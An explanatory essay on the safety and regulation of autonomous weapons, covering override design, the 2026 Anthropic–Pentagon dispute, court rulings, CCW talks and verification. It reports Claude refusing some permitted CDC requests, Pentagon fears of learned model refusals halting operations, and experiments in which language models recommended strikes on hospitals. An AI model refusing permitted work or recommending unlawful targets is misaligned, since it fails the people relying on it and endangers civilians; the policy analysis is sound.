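Suppose a munition's software stops it from diving on a tank because the tank is inside the no-strike zone around a hospital. The operator may have good reasons to override this. The hospital may have moved out last month, or the crew may have drawn the zone in the wrong place. A hospital can also lose its legal protection if fighters use it to attack, normally after they have ignored a warning. An override gives people more control, but it also lets an angry, mistaken or badly informed operator bypass the restriction.

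Whether overrides improve adherence to targeting restrictions depends on how often operators are right when they disagree with the software, which may be much less often than they are right in general. If wrongly attacking a hospital is ten times as bad as letting a tank escape, operators must be right in more than 10 of every 11 overrides for overriding to do more good than harm. Few armies could show that their operators meet this standard, because genuine overrides would be rare.

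The ability to lift a restriction also makes the munition less predictable, because its behaviour depends on a decision no one has made yet. An enemy who breaks into a radio link that can lift restrictions may be able to direct the munition at the hospital, whereas breaking into a link that can only stop attacks would just let them waste it.

Designers can make restrictions easier to add than to lift. Any operator could stop an attack or add a restriction at once, while lifting one would require a second person at headquarters and leave a record. This favours errors that spare people over errors that kill them. It also makes the munition slower to use on the rare occasions when the operator is right to lift a restriction.

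### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's objection

The munition's designers could assume that the army would control any override. In 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic clashed over whether a system's maker may place any limits on its military use. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

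The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute developed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them three days to agree. If they did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

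Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable models of the day, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but wrote that they needed guardrails "which don't exist today". He also said that the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

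His argument concerns adherence and predictability. In an email to the Pentagon, he based the limits on the company's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". The public statement gives no error rate, so readers must largely trust the company's judgement. The experiments in which language models recommended strikes on hospitals lend some support to his argument, although they tested advice, not weapons.

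The Pentagon's argument was about control. On 27 February Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memo that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic worried most about a model that attacks the wrong people, while the Pentagon worried most about one that stops working when soldiers depend on it.

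Both sides could therefore claim to defend human control. Anthropic wanted a human to remain involved in selecting and attacking targets, while the Pentagon wanted military commanders, not a company, to decide whether that involvement was required.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. On this evidence, Anthropic could not have shut down Claude during an operation. The company also could not see the military's prompts. A deployed model does not change by itself, and cloud providers and the Pentagon must test a new version before it replaces the old one. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the limit on autonomous warfare, which existed only in the contract.

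Michael also alleged that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, its leaders had told the military it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, the arrangement would not have worked in combat, since a crew with ten seconds left in a dive has no time to call. But the military would have had to call only for an exception, not for ordinary use. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

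The Pentagon's fear is more plausible if it concerns refusals that a model learns in training. The model already has these when it is delivered, and testers may miss the rare ones. By the trial-count formula, ruling out a refusal rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests without a refusal. Refusals have also caused trouble in practice. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone introduced the limits maliciously.

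An army that wants its weapons to keep to targeting restrictions needs software that sometimes refuses to attack. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, is designed to withhold permission for unlawful attacks. Such an army can therefore object only to refusals that it did not choose or cannot foresee.

### The vendor clause in NSPM-11

The White House memorandum of June 2026 turned the Pentagon's concern into general policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system the military depends on, or disable or degrade it. The memorandum also requires that no one outside the government be able to make material changes to such a system without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows, but may grant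 exceptions for up to a year.

This makes military sense because a government wouldn't buy artillery that the manufacturer could switch off, and an enemy could also gain control of a remote switch. But the clause weakens control over the weapons. If a manufacturer discovers that its classifier mistakes ambulances for personnel carriers, it can't ground the munitions itself and has to convince the government to do so. More people may die while officials consider the evidence. Requiring the government to act on such warnings within hours would reduce this danger, but the clause doesn't do so.

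The wording also leaves unclear whether an agency can meet the policy's standard through contracts alone, because a contract can forbid a company to use a capability but can't remove it. The wording doesn't specify whether a refusal learned before delivery "prevents use" of a system. If such a refusal does, the clause covers almost every commercial language model, since developers train nearly all of them to refuse some requests.

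### Two laws, two courts and two results

Hegseth carried out his threat in March and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair procedure, and had misused one of the two laws. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

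By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that this left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

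Supporters of the Pentagon thought the judge had missed the operational problem. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but it doesn't by itself justify barring defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, which Hegseth had also tried to do.

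On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader than the first. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but said the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

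Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, agreed with the Pentagon about which kind of failure mattered. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The majority relied instead on the company's role in training, possible future updates and reports of past refusals.

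Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Her distinction also makes sense for safety, because an army can plan around a limit only if the maker has disclosed it. The majority's best answer is that even a disclosed limit can cause refusals in cases nobody foresaw.

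Predictability came up in the case mainly as an argument against the vendor. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But replacing Claude with a rival removes Anthropic's restrictions without solving the unpredictability. A model that may refuse a lawful order for reasons nobody understands may also attack an unlawful target, which supports Anthropic's claim that such models should not select targets alone. Neither court had to decide whether that claim is true.

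The Pentagon planned to replace Claude (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law about hostile foreign actors to "every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

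Michael had not changed his mind by 20 November. "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War," he told CNBC, using the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two limits in Lin's order. It also cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The phase-out period allowed this, but using Claude in a war suggests that commanders did not expect it to fail suddenly.

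### Three ways to settle a conflict

An army can decide in advance how to handle such conflicts, or leave each one to whoever faces it. The three versions of the munition below show how much the method matters, using invented figures. The Brier score measures the error in operators' forecasts, so lower is better.

| Version | Wrong attacks started per 1,000 opportunities | Share that operators stop | Brier score |
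|---|---|---|---|
| Linked: breaks off without a link | 0.5 | 60% | 0.14 |
| Independent: has no link | 0.5 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Adaptive: retrains between flights | 0.3 | 30% | 0.25 |

**A fixed priority order.** The army ranks the three requirements and uses the second only to break ties in the first. It will choose the adaptive version if it puts adherence first, the linked version if it puts control first, and the independent version if it puts predictability first. This method is clear and hard to manipulate once the army has chosen the order, but it lets a tiny gain in the first requirement outweigh any loss in the others. The adaptive version is best on adherence by 0.2 wrong attacks per 1,000 opportunities, a difference that would take well over 100,000 trials of each version to confirm. An army that puts adherence first would still choose it, even though operators forecast its behaviour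 no better than if they had answered 50% every time.

The result can also depend on which wrong attacks the army counts. If it counts only those that operators fail to stop, the linked version has 0.20 per 1,000 (0.5 × 0.4) and the adaptive one has 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), so the linked version does better on adherence too.

An army can set **minimum levels for all three** requirements. Suppose it accepts at most 1 wrong attack started per 1,000 opportunities, requires operators to stop at least half of those wrong attacks, and sets a maximum Brier score of 0.15. Only the linked version passes. This approach prevents strength in one area from hiding a serious weakness in another, which is especially valuable when the people at risk have no say. But somebody has to choose the levels. If operators had to stop 70% of wrong attacks, no version would pass, and an army at war would come under pressure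 to lower the requirement. A minimum for intervention during the attack would also rule out an interceptor that has two seconds to hit a missile, even if it never endangered a civilian.

**A choice by mission.** The army could use the linked version near a town, where an operator's check matters most, and the independent one against an armoured column in empty country, where the enemy jams every radio and few other people are at risk. This uses each design where it works best and fits the legal duty to judge each attack in its circumstances. However, the commander who chooses also wants the mission to succeed, and can usually find a reason to make an exception. Each version needs its own trials, and crews have to know which one they are launching, or they may repeat the confusion over modes that helped cause the second Patriot shoot-down.

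The government can combine minimum levels with a choice by mission. It would fix the minimums in peacetime, with no exceptions for individual commanders, and commanders would choose among the versions that meet them. This is probably the most sensible arrangement, but a single set of minimums would have to be low enough for the hardest mission, which would make it too low for a munition used over a town. The government would therefore need separate minimums for a few broad types of mission, and would have to decide beforehand how to classify mixed cases, such as a village with three tanks in it.

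## What governments, the Red Cross and campaigners want the rules to require

An army can set minimum safety levels for its own weapons, but civilians in the country where it fights have no say in them. This is one reason the Red Cross, campaigners and many governments want international rules. They disagree about what those rules should require, partly because they mean different things by "safe".

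### Bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people

The Red Cross bases one of its two proposed bans directly on predictability. Since 2021 it has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, is based only partly on adherence to targeting restrictions. Software can fail to detect that a soldier has surrendered or been wounded, but the ban would apply even to a weapon that always detected this.

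For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) proposes limiting targets to objects that are military "by nature". The First Additional Protocol also lets armies attack objects that are military by location, purpose or use. A tank is always military by nature, but a farmhouse becomes a military objective by use when soldiers fire from it, and normally stops being one after they leave. A classifier may recognise a tank by its shape, but a farmhouse looks the same whoever is inside, so the limit removes a judgement that machines make badly. The military disadvantage is that these weapons could not attack the ordinary pickup trucks that many armed groups travel in, because the trucks are military only by use.

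Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. In its comments on a draft text, the group calls an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects a key component of meaningful human control, and argues that this understanding depends partly on predictability. By this standard, the brigade's munition could lack meaningful human control even with a perfect radio link, if its operators cannot tell what it will do in snow.

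### Governments that prefer existing law

The United States holds that existing law is sufficient and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats described this standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the weapon's surroundings. The position is mainly concerned with keeping to targeting restrictions, so if a weapon attacks only what the law allows, it matters less whether a person was supervising it.

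The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records the views of several governments. The United States wanted more work on how existing rules apply, and voluntary exchanges about each state's practices. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons have humanitarian advantages. It called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. One state could then require an operator to approve every attack, while another counted the order to launch as sufficient control.

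Britain's 2022 defence AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean that an operator supervises the weapon in real time or that a commander sets its limits beforehand. At the September meeting, Britain asked for further work grounded in humanitarian law and for a mandate with broad support.

A working paper that China submitted to the CCW in 2022 lists five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, and is usually read as meaning that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be terminated once it starts, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns from its environment until its abilities exceed human expectations.

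China's list touches on all three senses of "safe", but China would call a weapon unacceptable only if it failed in all of them, whereas the Red Cross would ban a weapon for unpredictability alone. China's definition therefore rules out fewer weapons. It wouldn't rule out a land mine, for example, because a land mine doesn't learn.

### The text that the experts agreed on

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements are not binding, but they are the most detailed text on these weapons that the major military powers have all accepted.

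According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that its definition of lethal autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. Like the Pentagon's Directive, the definition distinguishes between a specific group of targets that people have picked and a class of targets from which the system chooses, so it covers the brigade's munition. A drone that could attack on its own apparently counts too, even if its owner's rules always require an operator's consent.

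Control is the most developed part of the text. Paragraph 36 of the 1 September draft called for oversight by a responsible chain of command, an ability to deactivate the weapon, and assurances that only a human can change its target and mission parameters. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the same paragraph listed limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. The drafters therefore treated limits on targets as part of human control.

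The final text is weaker. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France said the gaps included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. *Росія не зняла заперечень*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The American delegation nevertheless called the paragraphs on control and human judgement a critical advance.

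The chair's summary addresses prediction in its measures to reduce risk, which are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This may demand less than the Red Cross wants, because a crew can understand that its munition might fail in snow without being able to predict how often it will.

An earlier version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), also included a rule against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. This rule is based on adherence to targeting restrictions, but it excludes very few weapons. Even a munition with a poor classifier could be used lawfully in an area of sea where the only ships are enemy warships.

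States can also accept the same words but interpret them differently. Before the text was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that it took "must" to reflect only duties each state already has. It also denied that "control and human judgment" requires constant direct control in every phase of an attack.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, had to decide what to do with these elements. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also wanted a treaty within a year.

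They did not get it. Early on 21 November, after all-night talks, the states gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument. The group will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

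Most states wanted more. Stop Killer Robots counted over 95 in favour of a treaty during the conference, and in October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, Anews reports. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal.

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments, and reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled deliberately, while the Americans had sought a text that everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian's report as relayed by РБК-Україна. France's position is unclear, because it had said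 in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

The same account lists China among the states willing to support a protocol. If a protocol adopted China's five conditions, China could sign it without giving up any weapon it is known to have.

Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. States also negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. Most states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Campaigners would have to choose between a strict treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons and a weak one with them. A strict treaty would still make it harder for those producers to sell such weapons abroad.

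### American policy since June 2026

National policy may matter more than the CCW in the next few years, because armies are buying the weapons now. The White House memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public report of a revised Directive, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. But the Pentagon may have revised it without saying so, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

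Experts disagree about how much the update should change. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls an update sensible and already expected. He sees more continuity than change in the memorandum, which makes commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI. But he adds that this accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to do so.

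The targeting doctrine of April 2026 points towards less direct human control. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in today's systems, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Operators would then be able to veto an attack but would not have to approve it, so it would go ahead if they did nothing.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. It says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that "unambiguous ethical guidelines" are needed, but it doesn't provide any. Bloomberg noted that the pending revision of the Directive might include them.

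Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building the organisation that will use autonomous weapons. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the department asked for roughly $54 billion for it in fiscal year 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports new internal deadlines for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. None of this breaks the existing Directive, but as the programmes grow, they will be harder to restrict in a later revision.

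### Four systems judged by each definition

The table applies the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon, and then each sense of "safe", to four kinds of system. The verdicts are for typical versions of each system in ordinary use.

| System | Autonomous weapon? | Attacks only permitted targets | People can stop it | People can foresee its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun | Yes | Yes, in clear airspace | Between attacks, rarely during one | Yes |
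| Anti-radar loitering munition | Yes | Right kind of object, but blind to bystanders | No | What it attacks, but not where |
| Drone that guides itself in the final approach | No | If the operator chose well | Until the link fails | Yes |
| AI agent that proposes targets | No | Not shown | If reviewers have time | No |

A ship's gun such as the Phalanx detects fast objects heading for the ship and shoots at them. Its makers designed it to stop missiles, but it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon because it can fire without an operator and could hit a crewed aircraft. It keeps to permitted targets as long as friendly and civilian aircraft stay away. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. The crew can switch off the automatic mode, but a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 km in five seconds, so they have almost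 no time to judge a single engagement. The gun's behaviour is easy to predict because it moves only with the ship and reacts to a narrow range of speeds and directions.

**The anti-radar munition** resembles the Harpy. It is autonomous because its users choose a class of radar signals and the munition selects the individual radar. It reliably attacks radars, but it can't detect whether one stands on an apartment block. The version judged here has no radio link, so nobody can recall it. Its users know it will dive on any radar that transmits a signal in the chosen class, but the enemy decides where and when those radars transmit, and could park a mobile one beside a school.

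**The self-guiding drone** is not autonomous, because a person has chosen the individual target. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way. According to Just Security, operators piloted them until the final dive, when the munition could pursue the selected target even without a link to the operator. If the operator chose the wrong target, such a drone will still pursue it, and its tracking software may switch to another vehicle that passes in front of the target. Its behaviour is otherwise easy to predict, because little can change in the few seconds it flies alone.

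In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters whose operators chose groups of targets on their screens. The drones' software could also identify and rank targets after losing the signal. If a small change let the software choose targets from a whole class of aircraft, instead of from the group an operator had picked, the drones would count as autonomous.

**The AI agent** does not fire weapons, and a person approves each strike, so it falls outside the definition. No published trial shows that such agents propose only lawful targets. Whether people control the result depends on how long they review each proposal, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each one may stop very few errors. The agent does not behave predictably, because it can choose its own sources and give different advice about the same situation.

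The agent has the weakest verdicts, yet none of the proposed bans on autonomous weapons would cover it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that selects targets and directs munitions should count as a weapon in its own right. It would include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would still leave out an agent that only proposes targets. It also offers a looser wording, any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would cover such an agent but also programs that plan fuel deliveries to a bomber base.

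### Each proposal draws the ban in a different place

The proposals differ in how they would treat these four systems. The Red Cross would probably allow the gun and the anti-radar munition, since both attack military objects, but it would limit the munition's area and flying time to keep its effects predictable. Stop Killer Robots might well reject the munition, because nobody can stop it after launch. The United States would ban neither, but its Directive requires senior review for the munition and exempts the gun. China's five conditions would not exclude any of the four, because each system either has a task that a person can end or doesn't learn in the field.

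If a software update enabled the brigade's munition to recognise soldiers as well as vehicles, the Red Cross and the campaigners would want it banned, however well it performed. The Pentagon would ask whether the earlier approval still applied now that the targets had changed. Someone who judges safety by adherence to targeting restrictions would ask for the munition's error rate, and in particular how often it attacked people who had surrendered.

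Choosing a definition also doesn't settle how strictly to apply terms such as "appropriate" human judgement, "meaningful" control and "sufficient" prediction. Both commanders set limits on time and space, one giving the munition 100 square kilometres and 40 minutes and the other 4 square kilometres and 5 minutes, so both could claim to comply with the draft of paragraph 36.

Vague terms can work in the law of war. Proportionality forbids "excessive" harm without giving a number, and military lawyers still manage to apply it. But lawyers work out what such terms mean by arguing about known cases, and armies rarely publish what their autonomous weapons did, so vague terms may be harder to apply to those weapons. A rule could instead set numerical limits for a few types of mission, such as a maximum search area near towns. States would still disagree about what the limits should be, but they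 could measure whether a weapon stayed within them.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside but carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each emitted. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test, because researchers can't yet examine a neural network and produce evidence of its future behaviour that all experts would accept.

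Each sense of "safe" is hard to verify for a different reason. To check that a weapon keeps to targeting restrictions, inspectors would need to run many trials on its real classifier, but no army will hand that over, because anyone who learns its errors can exploit them. To check human control, inspectors could look for a radio, but a single software setting may decide whether the munition waits for an operator's consent, and the owner can change that setting after they leave. To check predictability, they would have to measure how well another country's soldiers forecast what their own weapon will do.

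Sealed records could help investigators after an attack. The munition would store its pictures, scores and commands, and the army would publish a short code calculated from each record. Changing a single pixel would change the code, so the army couldn't quietly alter a record later. If investigators asked who had approved a strike, the army could open the record and prove it was the original. But nobody could force the army to open it, and a munition that loses its link and explodes may leave no record.

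Some limits are easier to check because they depend on hardware. An inspector can see that a seeker receives only radar signals, that a gun is bolted to a ship or that a drone carries fuel for only ten minutes. Negotiators who want a verifiable treaty might do better to restrict sensors, range and endurance than to define meaningful control, although these restrictions would also rule out some harmless weapons and allow some dangerous ones.

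A rule can be useful even when compliance is poorly verified. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, but armies have largely kept to it. However, they had little need for such lasers, whereas a munition that keeps working under jamming may decide a battle. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which states share information to reduce the risk of misunderstanding without agreeing to limits. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed in September would be one such measure, and would at least show what governments claim to do.

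### Objections to a weapon that is safe in every sense

Even if a weapon almost never attacked anything prohibited, stopped on command and behaved as its users expected, some people would still want to ban it, at least for use against human beings.

Many of them hold that letting a machine select a person to kill violates human dignity. On this view, even an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to kill is owed a decision by somebody who can understand what a death means. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Opponents reply that a soldier killed by artillery gets no such consideration either, because the gunners never see him. They add that if the machine kills fewer civilians, the dignity of those it kills has to be weighed against the lives of those it spares. The comparison with artillery is strong but incomplete, since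 a gunner's commander has at least decided to attack that place at that time. The dignity objection has little force against a gun that shoots at missiles, which is why the Red Cross and the campaigners single out weapons that target people.

Responsibility is a separate worry. Stop Killer Robots (2026) maintains that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. A weapon that is safe in all three senses meets much of this objection, because a commander who can foresee and stop an attack can fairly be held responsible for it. But even this weapon will occasionally kill the wrong person, and a court shouldn't convict a commander who took every reasonable precaution. Supporters of the weapon reply that the law already treats deaths from a stray shell as accidents, though the bereaved family may then get nothing. To help the family without treating the death as a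 crime, states could agree to pay compensation for every wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon, whoever was at fault. A 1972 treaty similarly makes states liable for damage their falling satellites cause on the ground.

A safer weapon could also make war more common. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers may die, and robots reduce that risk. CSIS reports that after an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. It concludes that sending machines instead makes economic and moral sense. A critic could use the same case to argue that a government with nobody to rescue will start wars more readily. If a new weapon halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

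The usual answer is that this argument applies to anything that protects soldiers, from body armour to cruise missiles, and few people would ban body armour. Weapons that defend a country cheaply may also deter an attack. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger for autonomous weapons, so the objection is more a reason to worry about how a government decides to go to war than a reason to reject a particular munition.

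Finally, the weapon may not stay with the army that tested it. The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Unlike plutonium, which is hard to find and dangerous to handle, a classifier can be copied onto a memory card. A group that captured the brigade's munition might delete the no-strike zone, widen the box and load a new target profile. The weapon would no longer be safe in any of the three senses, even though the brigade had done everything right.

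Sceptics reply that criminals ignore treaties and can already build crude versions from commercial drones. A ban would not stop them, but it could reduce their supply, since armed groups get many of their best weapons from state stockpiles. Designers can also make stolen munitions less useful by having them accept only mission files that carry the army's digital signature. This protects against a group that steals a few munitions, but not if a government gives the group both the munitions and the signing keys.
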